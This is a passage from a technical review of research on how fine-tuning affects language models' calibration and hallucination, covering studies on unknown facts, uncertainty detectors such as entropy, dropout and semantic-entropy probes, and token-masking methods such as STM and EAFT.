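They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To test which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and sixteen random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right with all ten sets. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions, varying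 the proportion of unknown facts.

The damage depended on the length of training. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every training answer, and the unknown examples hurt accuracy. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

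Across all their runs, a simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples).

If half the facts in a training set are unknown to the model, learning all of them therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The effect also extended to questions about seven relations that were absent from the training data, where the corresponding coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0. Training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was probably learning to generate answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

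The model learned unknown facts slowly even though they produce the largest gradients on the logits. This is probably because a pretrained network already links a familiar question to its answer, so a small change to the weights can make the model produce it. Unfamiliar facts have no such link to strengthen, so each one needs its own change to the weights.

The study measured accuracy but did not report the model's confidence in its new errors. It also covered only one model, which is now old. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15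 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set had only known facts.

However, Kaplan and colleagues doubt that this loss comes from models learning to answer whether or not they know the answer. In one experiment, they taught models the countries of up to a million invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the invented places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 when the names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models had the same amount of practice in answering questions about unknown places in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to interference between similar facts.

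This is good evidence against the idea that any practice in answering unknown questions makes a model forget what it knows. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because the test questions all concerned facts the model had known well. A model might keep those facts and still learn to invent answers when it doesn't know them. A habit of answering confidently could also depend on a question looking familiar. If so, it would spread less from training on random identifiers than from training on realistic names.

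### What models do with unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests that when a model cannot learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, it learns a "blind guess", which is the single distribution of responses that gives the lowest total loss across all those questions. It then falls back on this guess when it is asked an unfamiliar question later.

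They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right answer a probability below about 0.70. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly. The models trained on these sets both tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

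The first model behaved as the proper-scoring argument predicts. It was trained on only one label per question, but because it could not predict the labels of unfamiliar questions, it learned to be unsure about them. Having one label per question need not cause overconfidence if the model generalises from the examples instead of memorising them.

The same blind guess can be misleading on open questions. On TriviaQA, a model trained only on correct answers gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Its training data contained only direct answers, so it answered unfamiliar questions directly too. It might spread its probability over many names, but a user would see only the one it produced, with no sign of doubt.

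Whether a model guesses blindly also depends on how the reward in reinforcement learning treats abstention. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When there was no penalty for abstaining, it increasingly abstained.

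### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

If a model copies the responses attached to unfamiliar examples, changing those responses should change how it responds when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, replacing the answer to every unknown fact with "I don't know".

| Training labels for unknown facts | Stopping point | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right answers as a share of all questions |
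|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the downside of abstaining. The relabelled model was right more often when it answered, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. But it gave fewer right answers overall, so it must have declined some questions that the ordinary model answered correctly. Its total fell by about two points with longer training, compared with about four for the ordinary model. These figures show that the relabelled model got better at choosing when to abstain, but not whether its probabilities became better calibrated.

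Kang and colleagues checked whether the improvement came simply from seeing "I don't know" more often. They asked the pretrained Llama 2 each TriviaQA question twelve times and treated the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. A model trained with "I don't know" as the label for these unfamiliar questions abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, also learned to abstain, but it did so about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

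## How can a training procedure tell which tokens the model is uncertain about?

Gekhman and colleagues identified the facts a model did not know by comparing 170 of its answers to each question with the right one. This takes a lot of computation and gives only one result per question. Several methods for protecting calibration treat individual tokens differently, so they need a signal that is practical to compute for a whole dataset and precise enough to pick out "Lyon" in "She was born in Lyon". An uncertainty detector is any signal that a training procedure uses to identify the tokens a model is uncertain about.

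### The target's probability and the token entropy

The measure that needs the least extra compute is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training example, called the target. SFT already computes this probability because the loss is its negative log. Token entropy also needs almost no extra compute, since it comes from the same forward pass (one run of the text through the network). Entropy depends only on how the model spreads its probability across tokens, whereas the target's probability also depends on which token the example happens to contain. The invented numbers below show the four ways the two can combine.

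| Target token | Model's distribution | Target probability | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5", the right answer to a sum | "5" 0.97, "6" 0.03 | 0.97 (high) | 0.19 (low) |
| "6", in the same place | "5" 0.97, "6" 0.03 | 0.03 (low) | 0.19 (low) |
| "the", after "She walked into" | "the" 0.5, sixteen other words share the rest equally | 0.50 (high) | 3.0 (high) |
| "essentially", where seven other words would do | 0.125 for each of the eight | 0.125 (low) | 3.0 (high) |

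When the target is "5", the model is confident and the label agrees with its prediction. When the target is "6", the entropy is the same, but the label contradicts a confident prediction, so either the model or the label is wrong. "The" is the word the model rates most likely in a place where many others would fit. "Essentially" is one of several suitable wordings, but the entropy and the target's probability would be the same if the model were uncertain which of eight towns a botanist was born in.

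Averaging over many tokens does not remove the ambiguity. As *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, a fully calibrated model satisfies

average loss = average entropy = H(Y|X) + I(Y; X | q).

H(Y|X) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty about the next token Y that remains given all the preceding text X. The second term is the epistemic part, the information about Y that the text contains but the model's prediction q leaves out. An average loss of two bits per token could come entirely from either part or from any mix of the two.

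Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue that a training procedure should not rely on either number alone. If it emphasises tokens with high entropy, it will single out fillers such as "umm", which carry little meaning. If it emphasises tokens with low probability, it will try to correct "essentially" even though "basically" would have been just as good. They combine the two numbers by comparing ranks. R is the target's position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable, and E[R] = Σ i × pᵢ is the average position of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. Their indicator is

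I = 2^(f(R) − f(E[R])), where f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1).

A value below 1 means that the target ranks lower than expected given the model's uncertainty. In the table, "6" scores 0.79, "5" scores 1.01 and "the" scores 1.54, while "essentially" scores about 1 if it ranks near the middle of the eight. The indicator therefore distinguishes the conflict over "6" from the harmless choice of "essentially". However, the botanist's town would also score about 1, so the indicator cannot distinguish a missing fact from a choice of phrasing. Yu and colleagues designed it to improve mathematical reasoning by giving confident mistakes more weight in training, which does not require this distinction.

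They also inserted noise into training text and measured how much of it each method ranked among the most important 10% of tokens. An entropy-based method ranked 55% of the noise there, a probability-based method 40%, and the combined indicator 26%. Random selection would have put about 10% there, so even the combined indicator ranks noise as important more often than chance would.

### Variation under dropout

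Another approach is to disturb the network at random with dropout and check whether its prediction changes from one forward pass to the next. If every pass divides its probability evenly between "began" and "started", the uncertainty is probably aleatoric. If one pass strongly favours one town and the next pass another, the network has no stable answer, which suggests that it lacks the fact. The standard formulas are

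aleatoric uncertainty = average over passes of H(p),

epistemic uncertainty = H(average of p over passes) − average over passes of H(p).

Suppose a model gives two town names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one pass, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The averaged distribution is even and has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pass has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty. If both passes instead give "began" and "started" probabilities of 0.5 each, the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

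Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, used 100 passes for their dropout estimates. That is impractical inside a training loop, so they tested whether measurements from a single pass could replace the estimates. Across several models, the loss on the target correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty than entropy did, while entropy correlated more strongly with aleatoric uncertainty. They conclude that loss is a good proxy for epistemic uncertainty and takes little compute.

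This comparison between two detectors does not show that either one identifies what a model knows. Early in training, the tokens with high epistemic uncertainty included the marker that ends a speaker's turn. Later, they shifted to content such as arithmetic. An unfamiliar format therefore registers as missing knowledge, although a model needs very little training to learn where a turn ends.

The dropout estimates also depend on the settings. Liu and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty rises with the dropout rate and that models differ in how strongly they respond, partly because some have dropout in more places than others. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another. Some developers release models with dropout disabled, so *Distilling What Matters* (2026) turns it on at a rate of 0.1 before measuring. If a model was never trained with dropout, its predictions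 may vary because it hasn't adapted to the disturbance, even where it would otherwise reliably predict the right answer.

Other methods change the weights directly. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes one, TokUR, which makes random changes to LoRA weights. The paper proposes an estimate that needs less compute, based on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

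### Agreement between sampled answers

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about what an answer means and ignores how it is worded. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the usual procedure. One samples about ten answers to a question, and a second model checks whether each answer implies the others. Answers that imply each other go into the same cluster C. If p(C) is the share of answers in a cluster, then

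semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the clusters.

Ten different ways of saying "Paris" give zero. Five answers naming one town and five naming another give one bit, however they are phrased.

This removes most of the uncertainty about wording, but some questions have several right answers. Asked to name a French botanist, a knowledgeable model may give ten different names. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) argues more generally that detectors based on repeated sampling or output probabilities mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty or a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

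Sampling takes five to ten times as much compute per question. An estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Semantic entropy also scores the answer as a whole, so a training procedure that assigned this score to every token would flag "She was born in" as uncertain along with "Lyon".

With very few samples, agreement is only a moderately good guide to correctness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared each answer with three further samples on 100 TriviaQA questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model family and 0.790 for another, while the models' stated confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors respectively. All the samples supported the wrong answer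 in four of the nine cases and two of the eight. More samples would give a finer score, but they would not help detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Probes and labels from a larger model

Kossen and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling once the detector is in use. They computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions, labeled each question high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations during a single answer. This requires no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. The probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 across models and datasets, and slightly lower when it used activations from before the answer began.

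Some of this accuracy came from a shortcut. One dataset contained many yes/no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because their answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well there by recognising the type of question. A second test controlled for this by giving Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

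The researchers then used the probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar datasets, the probes did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On datasets left out of training, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model, but full sampling was still better. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects a model is good at, which helps little when the subjects change.

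These probes evaluate whole answers. For individual tokens, human annotators can mark the words that state a checkable fact, but they cannot tell from the text which facts a particular model knows. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model to supply the labels. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be unsure of the next word, but a larger one will be almost certain, so the small model's uncertainty is epistemic. After "Vänern is", both models will be unsure because many continuations are possible.

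They trained linear probes on the small model's activations to predict whether the larger model would be confident. They used only tokens where the small model's entropy was between two and three bits, and trained the probes only on Wikipedia articles newer than the models. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

| Text used for testing | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
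|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The best threshold on LLaMA 7B's own entropy scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. This understates how useful entropy is, because the test covered only a narrow range of entropy values. Over all tokens, the entropies of the small and large models are strongly correlated, so a threshold would do better. But the result still shows that activations contain information that the entropy does not. It is also the most direct evidence that a detector can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary text.

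The task was easier than it would be during training, because the test sets had equal numbers of both kinds of token and left out intermediate cases, in which the larger model was neither nearly certain nor about as unsure as the small one. With those cases included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B with labels from the 65B model fell from about 85% to about 75%. In real text, one kind of token is much more common than the other, which usually means more false alarms. The labels are also imperfect, because the small model's uncertainty about a fact counts as aleatoric if the larger model hasn't learned that fact either.

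The larger model is needed only to label the probe's training data, and afterwards the probe adds almost no computation. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model or training. They put one of the small model's own candidate tokens into the prompt as a hint, repeated the original text, and measured whether the model became more certain. The idea is that a model will copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but will still spread its probability if several continuations are valid. The method's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 for LLaMA models but close to chance for Pythia.

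### What a model learns when it is trained to assess itself

Developers can train the model itself to predict whether it will be right, rather than attach a probe to a frozen model. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this on ten open models with multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe to predict, before the model answered, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The topics in the test questions did not appear in training.

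Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with this probability at only 0.04, while after training, the probe's prediction correlated with it at 0.73. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of using a probe instead of stated confidence, but the probe's prediction after training is clearly informative.

What it tracks depends on the question. The researchers compared it with the model's accuracy, meaning the probability on the correct option, and with its output consistency, which is

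1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the trained score correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options, even though actual accuracy was close to zero on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the score correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On science or medicine questions, the scores of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency.

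Yax and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model to estimate how concentrated its own answers are, which works on any subject. They conclude that the model also learns how well it performs on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar questions. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on semantic entropy transfer better than probes trained on correctness.

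Detectors that rely only on the model's own outputs can miss its confident errors. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may be as confident in it as in a fact. Its entropy will be low, its answers will agree with each other, and they may stay the same under dropout. A detector can catch such an error if it has outside information, such as the correct answer or a record of the model's mistakes on very similar questions. The probability the model assigns to the training label provides some of this information, but a low value can mean either that the model is confidently wrong or that the label is incorrect.

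### Detectors and changing weights

A probe needs examples of uncertainty to learn from, but a strong model may answer nearly all the training questions correctly. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) made models worse at easy questions. They either applied dropout to the attention layers or trained the model to raise its loss on easy science questions, a form of "unlearning". They trained a probe on the impaired model's activations, then used it on the original model with much harder questions.

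The experiments covered twelve settings: three models, two sets of hard questions, and activations from before or after the answer. Dropout improved the Brier score over that of a probe trained on the unimpaired model in eleven settings, and unlearning did so in ten. Most of the improvement was in calibration. AUROC rose in only six settings with dropout and four with unlearning.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 24.7% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. When the probe used activations from before the answer, dropout reduced its ECE from 0.728 to 0.275 but raised its AUROC only from 0.550 to 0.592. Its Brier score of 0.267 was still worse than the 0.186 from a constant confidence of 24.7%, although choosing that constant would require knowing the accuracy in advance. On an easy test set, the dropout-trained probes had a worse Brier score than the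 ordinary probes in five of six settings. Much of the benefit on hard questions therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall, which would do little to help choose which tokens to protect.

Hager and colleagues kept their changes to the weights small because a probe trained on one version of a model may not work on a version that differs too much. Their results suggest that a probe can tolerate modest changes, but the experiment did not track one through ordinary fine-tuning. A probe fitted to the base model could gradually lose accuracy as fine-tuning alters the activations it reads.

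A fixed list of uncertain tokens will also become outdated, because the model learns some of the facts on it. The list can change a lot. Liu and colleagues, for example, observed that high uncertainty moves from turn markers to arithmetic. Recomputing the target's probability or the entropy at every step takes almost no extra compute, but recomputing semantic entropy requires sampling another ten answers to every question.

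Recomputing also has a problem when the detector depends on the model's output probabilities, because overconfidence distorts them. In the earlier botanist example, three training steps reduced the entropy from 1.08 to 0.62 nats, whether or not the label was right. A detector that flags tokens above 0.7 nats would have flagged the birthplace at first but not three steps later. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) uses both entropy and the KL divergence from a reference model, which can still flag a token after its entropy has fallen.

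## What happens when the gradient is masked or reduced on selected tokens?

Once a detector has flagged a token, a developer can change how much that token counts in training. Ordinary SFT counts every token in the example response equally. The weighted version of its loss is

L = −Σ wₜ ln p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in the response,

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the target at position t, and wₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies the gradient, so the push on the target's logit shrinks from 1 − p to w(1 − p). Gradient masking uses only the weights 0 and 1. A token with a weight of 0 causes no direct update, but it stays in the text that the model reads when it predicts later tokens.

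Several recent methods use this loss and differ mainly in how they set the weight. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses Selective Token Masking (STM), which drops targets to which the model assigns low probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests dropping only "confident conflicts", which are improbable targets where the model's entropy is low. Its main method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), weights every token by the model's entropy at that position. The paper compares EAFT with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), an earlier method that weights each token by the target's probability. Liu and colleagues, whose dropout measurements appeared in the last section, apply the training loss only to the quarter of tokens where it is highest and use a different loss for the rest.

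The table applies these rules to the four example tokens from the last section.

| Target token | Probability | Entropy in bits | STM | Conflict masking | EAFT | DFT | High-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5", the right answer to a sum | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.97 | 0 |
| "6", in the same place | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 1 |
| "the", after "She walked into" | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
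| "essentially", one of eight equal options | 0.125 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 1 |

For the conflict-masking column, we assume that "6" is among the lowest 15% of tokens on both measures. For the last column, we assume that the quarter of tokens with the highest loss are those with a probability below about 0.4. This roughly matches Wu and colleagues' data, where the usual threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.4 and removes between 20% and 26% of tokens.

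STM and high-loss training treat every token in the table in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues drop the targets that would change the model most, so that it keeps its old skills. Liu and colleagues train on those targets because they want the model to learn new material, and it has the most to learn from them. Diao and colleagues try to preserve old skills while teaching new material by limiting updates only where the model already has a firm prediction.

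None of these rules was designed to preserve uncertainty about facts. If a model splits its probability equally among eight possible birthplaces for a botanist, the correct town has the same probability and entropy as "essentially". STM would mask it, EAFT would give it a weight of 0.69, and high-loss training would give it full weight.

### Leaving out improbable targets

STM starts from an instruction-tuned model and runs one forward pass over the training data to compute the perplexity of each target token. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. STM then excludes targets with perplexity above a threshold, usually 2.5, from the loss throughout training.

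Wu and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each on either MBPP, a set of short Python problems with only 374 training examples, or MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They then measured accuracy on the trained task and on four others, including GSM8K and the science test ARC-Challenge. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B trained on MBPP, as percentages of the original scores.

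| Tokens left out | Share of tokens | Change on the trained task | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −21.8% | −38.2% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 6.3% | −11.4% | −2.9% |
| Perplexity above 25 | 12.3% | −8.8% | −2.5% |
| Perplexity above 10 | 15.1% | −10.4% | −0.7% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 | 23.8% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| Perplexity above 1.5 | 26.1% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| Random tokens | 25% | −15.6% | −8.6% |
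| Lowest perplexity | 25% | −18.7% | −7.9% |

For Gemma, masking the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001 prevented most of the damage to other tasks. But a random mask also prevented about 30 of the 38 points of damage, so much of the benefit did not depend on which tokens were masked. For Llama 3 8B, performance on other tasks fell by an average of 34.7% with no mask, 40.4% with a random mask and 0.2% with STM. The Llama result is therefore stronger evidence for selecting tokens by perplexity than the Gemma result.

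One sweep varied the masking threshold when fine-tuning Llama on MATH. The original model scored 72.6% on GSM8K, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 48.6%. With 1.7% of tokens masked the score was 69.3%, with 11.0% it was 77.6%, and with 22.2% it was 75.1%. ARC-Challenge scores followed a similar pattern. The best threshold can vary with the test, but masking only 1.7% of tokens recovered most of the lost GSM8K accuracy.

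The best choice of tokens to skip seems to depend on the model being trained. When Wu and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma to select tokens for the 2-billion-parameter version to skip, the smaller model lost 3.8% on other tasks and 7.3% on the trained task. A larger model assigns low probability to fewer targets, so its selection leaves in some tokens that are difficult for the smaller model.

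The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning overstates STM's advantage, because ordinary fine-tuning did badly even on the task it was meant to teach. Lowering the learning rate for Llama from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ cut its average performance drop on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its score on Python problems rose slightly above the original. STM was still better at the lower rate, but only by about three points on other tasks and one on the trained task.

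Some of the apparent forgetting may also reflect a change in output format. Mistral 7B scored 31.7% on GSM8K before training and exactly 0% after ordinary training on MATH. Training on harder mathematics is unlikely to have erased all the model's arithmetic ability. The scoring program looked for the answer after a particular marker, which the model may have stopped writing. Training with 3.7% of tokens masked kept the score at 31.0%.

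STM also changes the model's weights much less than ordinary training does. When Llama was trained on MBPP, the L2 norm of its weight update was 17.75 with ordinary training and 0.55 with STM. The smaller update plausibly explains some of the reduction in forgetting, but probably not all of it. When dropout and weight decay limited ordinary training to updates of about the same size, the model still lost 3.5% to 11.2% on other tasks.

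Wu and colleagues did not measure calibration. The closest they came was measuring how varied the model's responses were. They gave Llama 100 MATH questions, sampled four responses to each, and computed self-BLEU, which rises as the wording of the responses overlaps more. It was 20.5 before training, 40.3 after ordinary training on MBPP and 40.8 after STM, with both trained at the lowest learning rate. STM therefore did not stop the responses from becoming more alike. Accuracy on those questions also rose, from 44.8% to 56.5% with ordinary training and 58.3% with STM, so some of the extra overlap may come from more responses reaching the right answer. Whatever the cause, the result does not support the idea that a model that keeps its skills also keeps its original spread of answers.

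### Confident conflicts and entropy weights

Diao and colleagues argue that a target's probability alone cannot identify the harmful targets, an objection that would also apply to STM. A target can be improbable because the model is uncertain and has something to learn, or because the model puts most of its probability on another token. The researchers found a cluster of targets of the second kind in example responses written by people or stronger models, though such targets are rare in text the model generates itself. Many were names, such as "Jayden", or rare terms, and some were noise. In a pilot experiment, masking tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability removed most of the forgetting on their general tests.

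They argue that these conflicts produce very large gradients, but the difference is modest at the level of logits. For "6" in the table above, the target's logit gets an upward push of 0.97 and the logit of "5" gets an equal downward push, so the gradient has length 1.37. For "essentially", the downward push is shared among seven other words and the length is 0.94. The gradient for "6" is therefore only about 1.5 times as long, although the effects on the weights could differ more.

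EAFT reduces the influence of conflicts without a threshold. Its weight is

w = (entropy of the 20 most likely tokens) / ln 20,

with entropy in natural-log units, so w is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when 20 tokens are equally likely. With this weight, the gradient for "6" is less than a tenth as long as the one for "essentially". The calculation takes little extra memory, and the entropy of the top 20 tokens had a correlation of 0.999 with the entropy of the full distribution.

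The main experiments used 19,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. Other runs used medical questions and examples of software tool use. The table gives average scores.

| Model and training data | Trained task: before | SFT | EAFT | General tests: before | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
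| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

Judged by average benchmark scores, EAFT kept more general ability than SFT in all five settings and learned almost as much. But for Qwen3 4B trained on mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from a Chinese test of pronoun resolution, where SFT scored 74.5 and EAFT 83.7. Their MMLU scores differed by only 0.1. Diao and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its average over all the evaluated benchmarks, so the scores are not an independent test of the chosen models.

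DFT caused more forgetting than SFT on Qwen2.5 32B and GLM4 9B, even though it gives improbable targets very little weight, as STM does. This counts against the simple view that improbable targets cause the forgetting. DFT also taught the models less mathematics than SFT in all three comparisons. These experiments did not include STM, so they do not show whether a hard mask would have done better.

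Other versions of the entropy weight, such as its square or cube, also reduced forgetting. A hard mask that removed the lowest-entropy 15% of tokens prevented forgetting, but its average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs for the new task. But the mask also removed low-entropy tokens where the label agreed with the model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the conflicts. The experiment also had no random mask for comparison, which matters because random masking helped so much in Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

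EAFT does little to keep a model unsure where it was unsure before. It gives uncertain tokens the largest weights, and the loss on high-entropy tokens fell about as quickly as with SFT. The model therefore learned to predict these targets with more confidence over ten passes through the data.

The weight does slow the rise in confidence somewhat, because it falls as the model becomes surer. In the earlier example of a botanist with three possible birthplaces, three ordinary training steps raised the probability of the labelled town from 0.40 to 0.81 and lowered entropy from 1.08 to 0.62 nats. With EAFT weights recomputed at each step, the same three steps raise the probability to 0.60 and lower entropy to 0.94 nats. The model still becomes more confident in the label, whether or not the label is correct.

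Diao and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they acknowledge that EAFT can preserve confident errors. EAFT is based on the assumption that a confident prediction reflects knowledge worth keeping. When the prediction is wrong, its low weight slows the correction, so they advise against using EAFT to update outdated facts.

### Training on the tokens that others leave out

Liu and colleagues tested their method on three small pretrained models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, training each for one pass over instruction data or grade-school mathematics. At each stage, they used only the 25% of tokens that scored highest on loss, entropy or a measure of how much of the loss further training could remove. As a control, they used a random 25%.

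Selecting tokens by loss was the only option that consistently and significantly beat ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares responses to open-ended instructions. Random selection did not, so the gain did not come only from training on fewer tokens. The 25% cut-off was arbitrary, and no others were tested.

Despite the improvement, models trained only on high-loss tokens got worse at following precise instructions and at other tasks outside the training data, which fits Wu and colleagues' account. The two studies differ more in their recommendations than in their evidence. Both suggest that training on surprising targets can damage other abilities, but Liu and colleagues found that these targets were the most useful for learning to respond to instructions. Their models had only been pretrained and still had to learn this skill, whereas Wu and colleagues started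 with models that already followed instructions.

To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues put a different loss on the remaining 75% of tokens. This is self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the full probability distribution of a reference model instead of a single target:

loss on a remaining token = −Σ p_ref ln p, summed over all possible next tokens.

The loss is lowest when the trained model's distribution matches the reference distribution. If the reference gives "began" and "started" a probability of 0.5 each, the trained model should too, whereas training on a single label would push it towards one of them. Adding this loss term improved results on AlpacaEval and other tasks.

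Self-distillation gives the model an explicit target for its uncertainty on the remaining tokens, which masking alone does not. The quality of that target depends on the reference model, which here was the same base model after ordinary SFT on the same data. If ordinary SFT had made the reference overconfident, the new model would learn the same overconfidence. The reported gains are in response quality and task accuracy, so they do not show whether this happened.

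### How the weights affect a calibrated model

A rule that depends on the target can make a calibrated model less calibrated. Take the earlier example in which the answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and suppose the model already gives A a probability of 0.7. The push on A's logit is +0.3 when the label is A and −0.7 when it is B. These pushes cancel out on average in ordinary SFT, but unequal weights can prevent them from cancelling.

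| Method | Weight when the label is A | Weight when the label is B | Average push on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| STM, threshold 2.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.21 |
| DFT | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.084 |
| EAFT | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| High-loss training without distillation | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |

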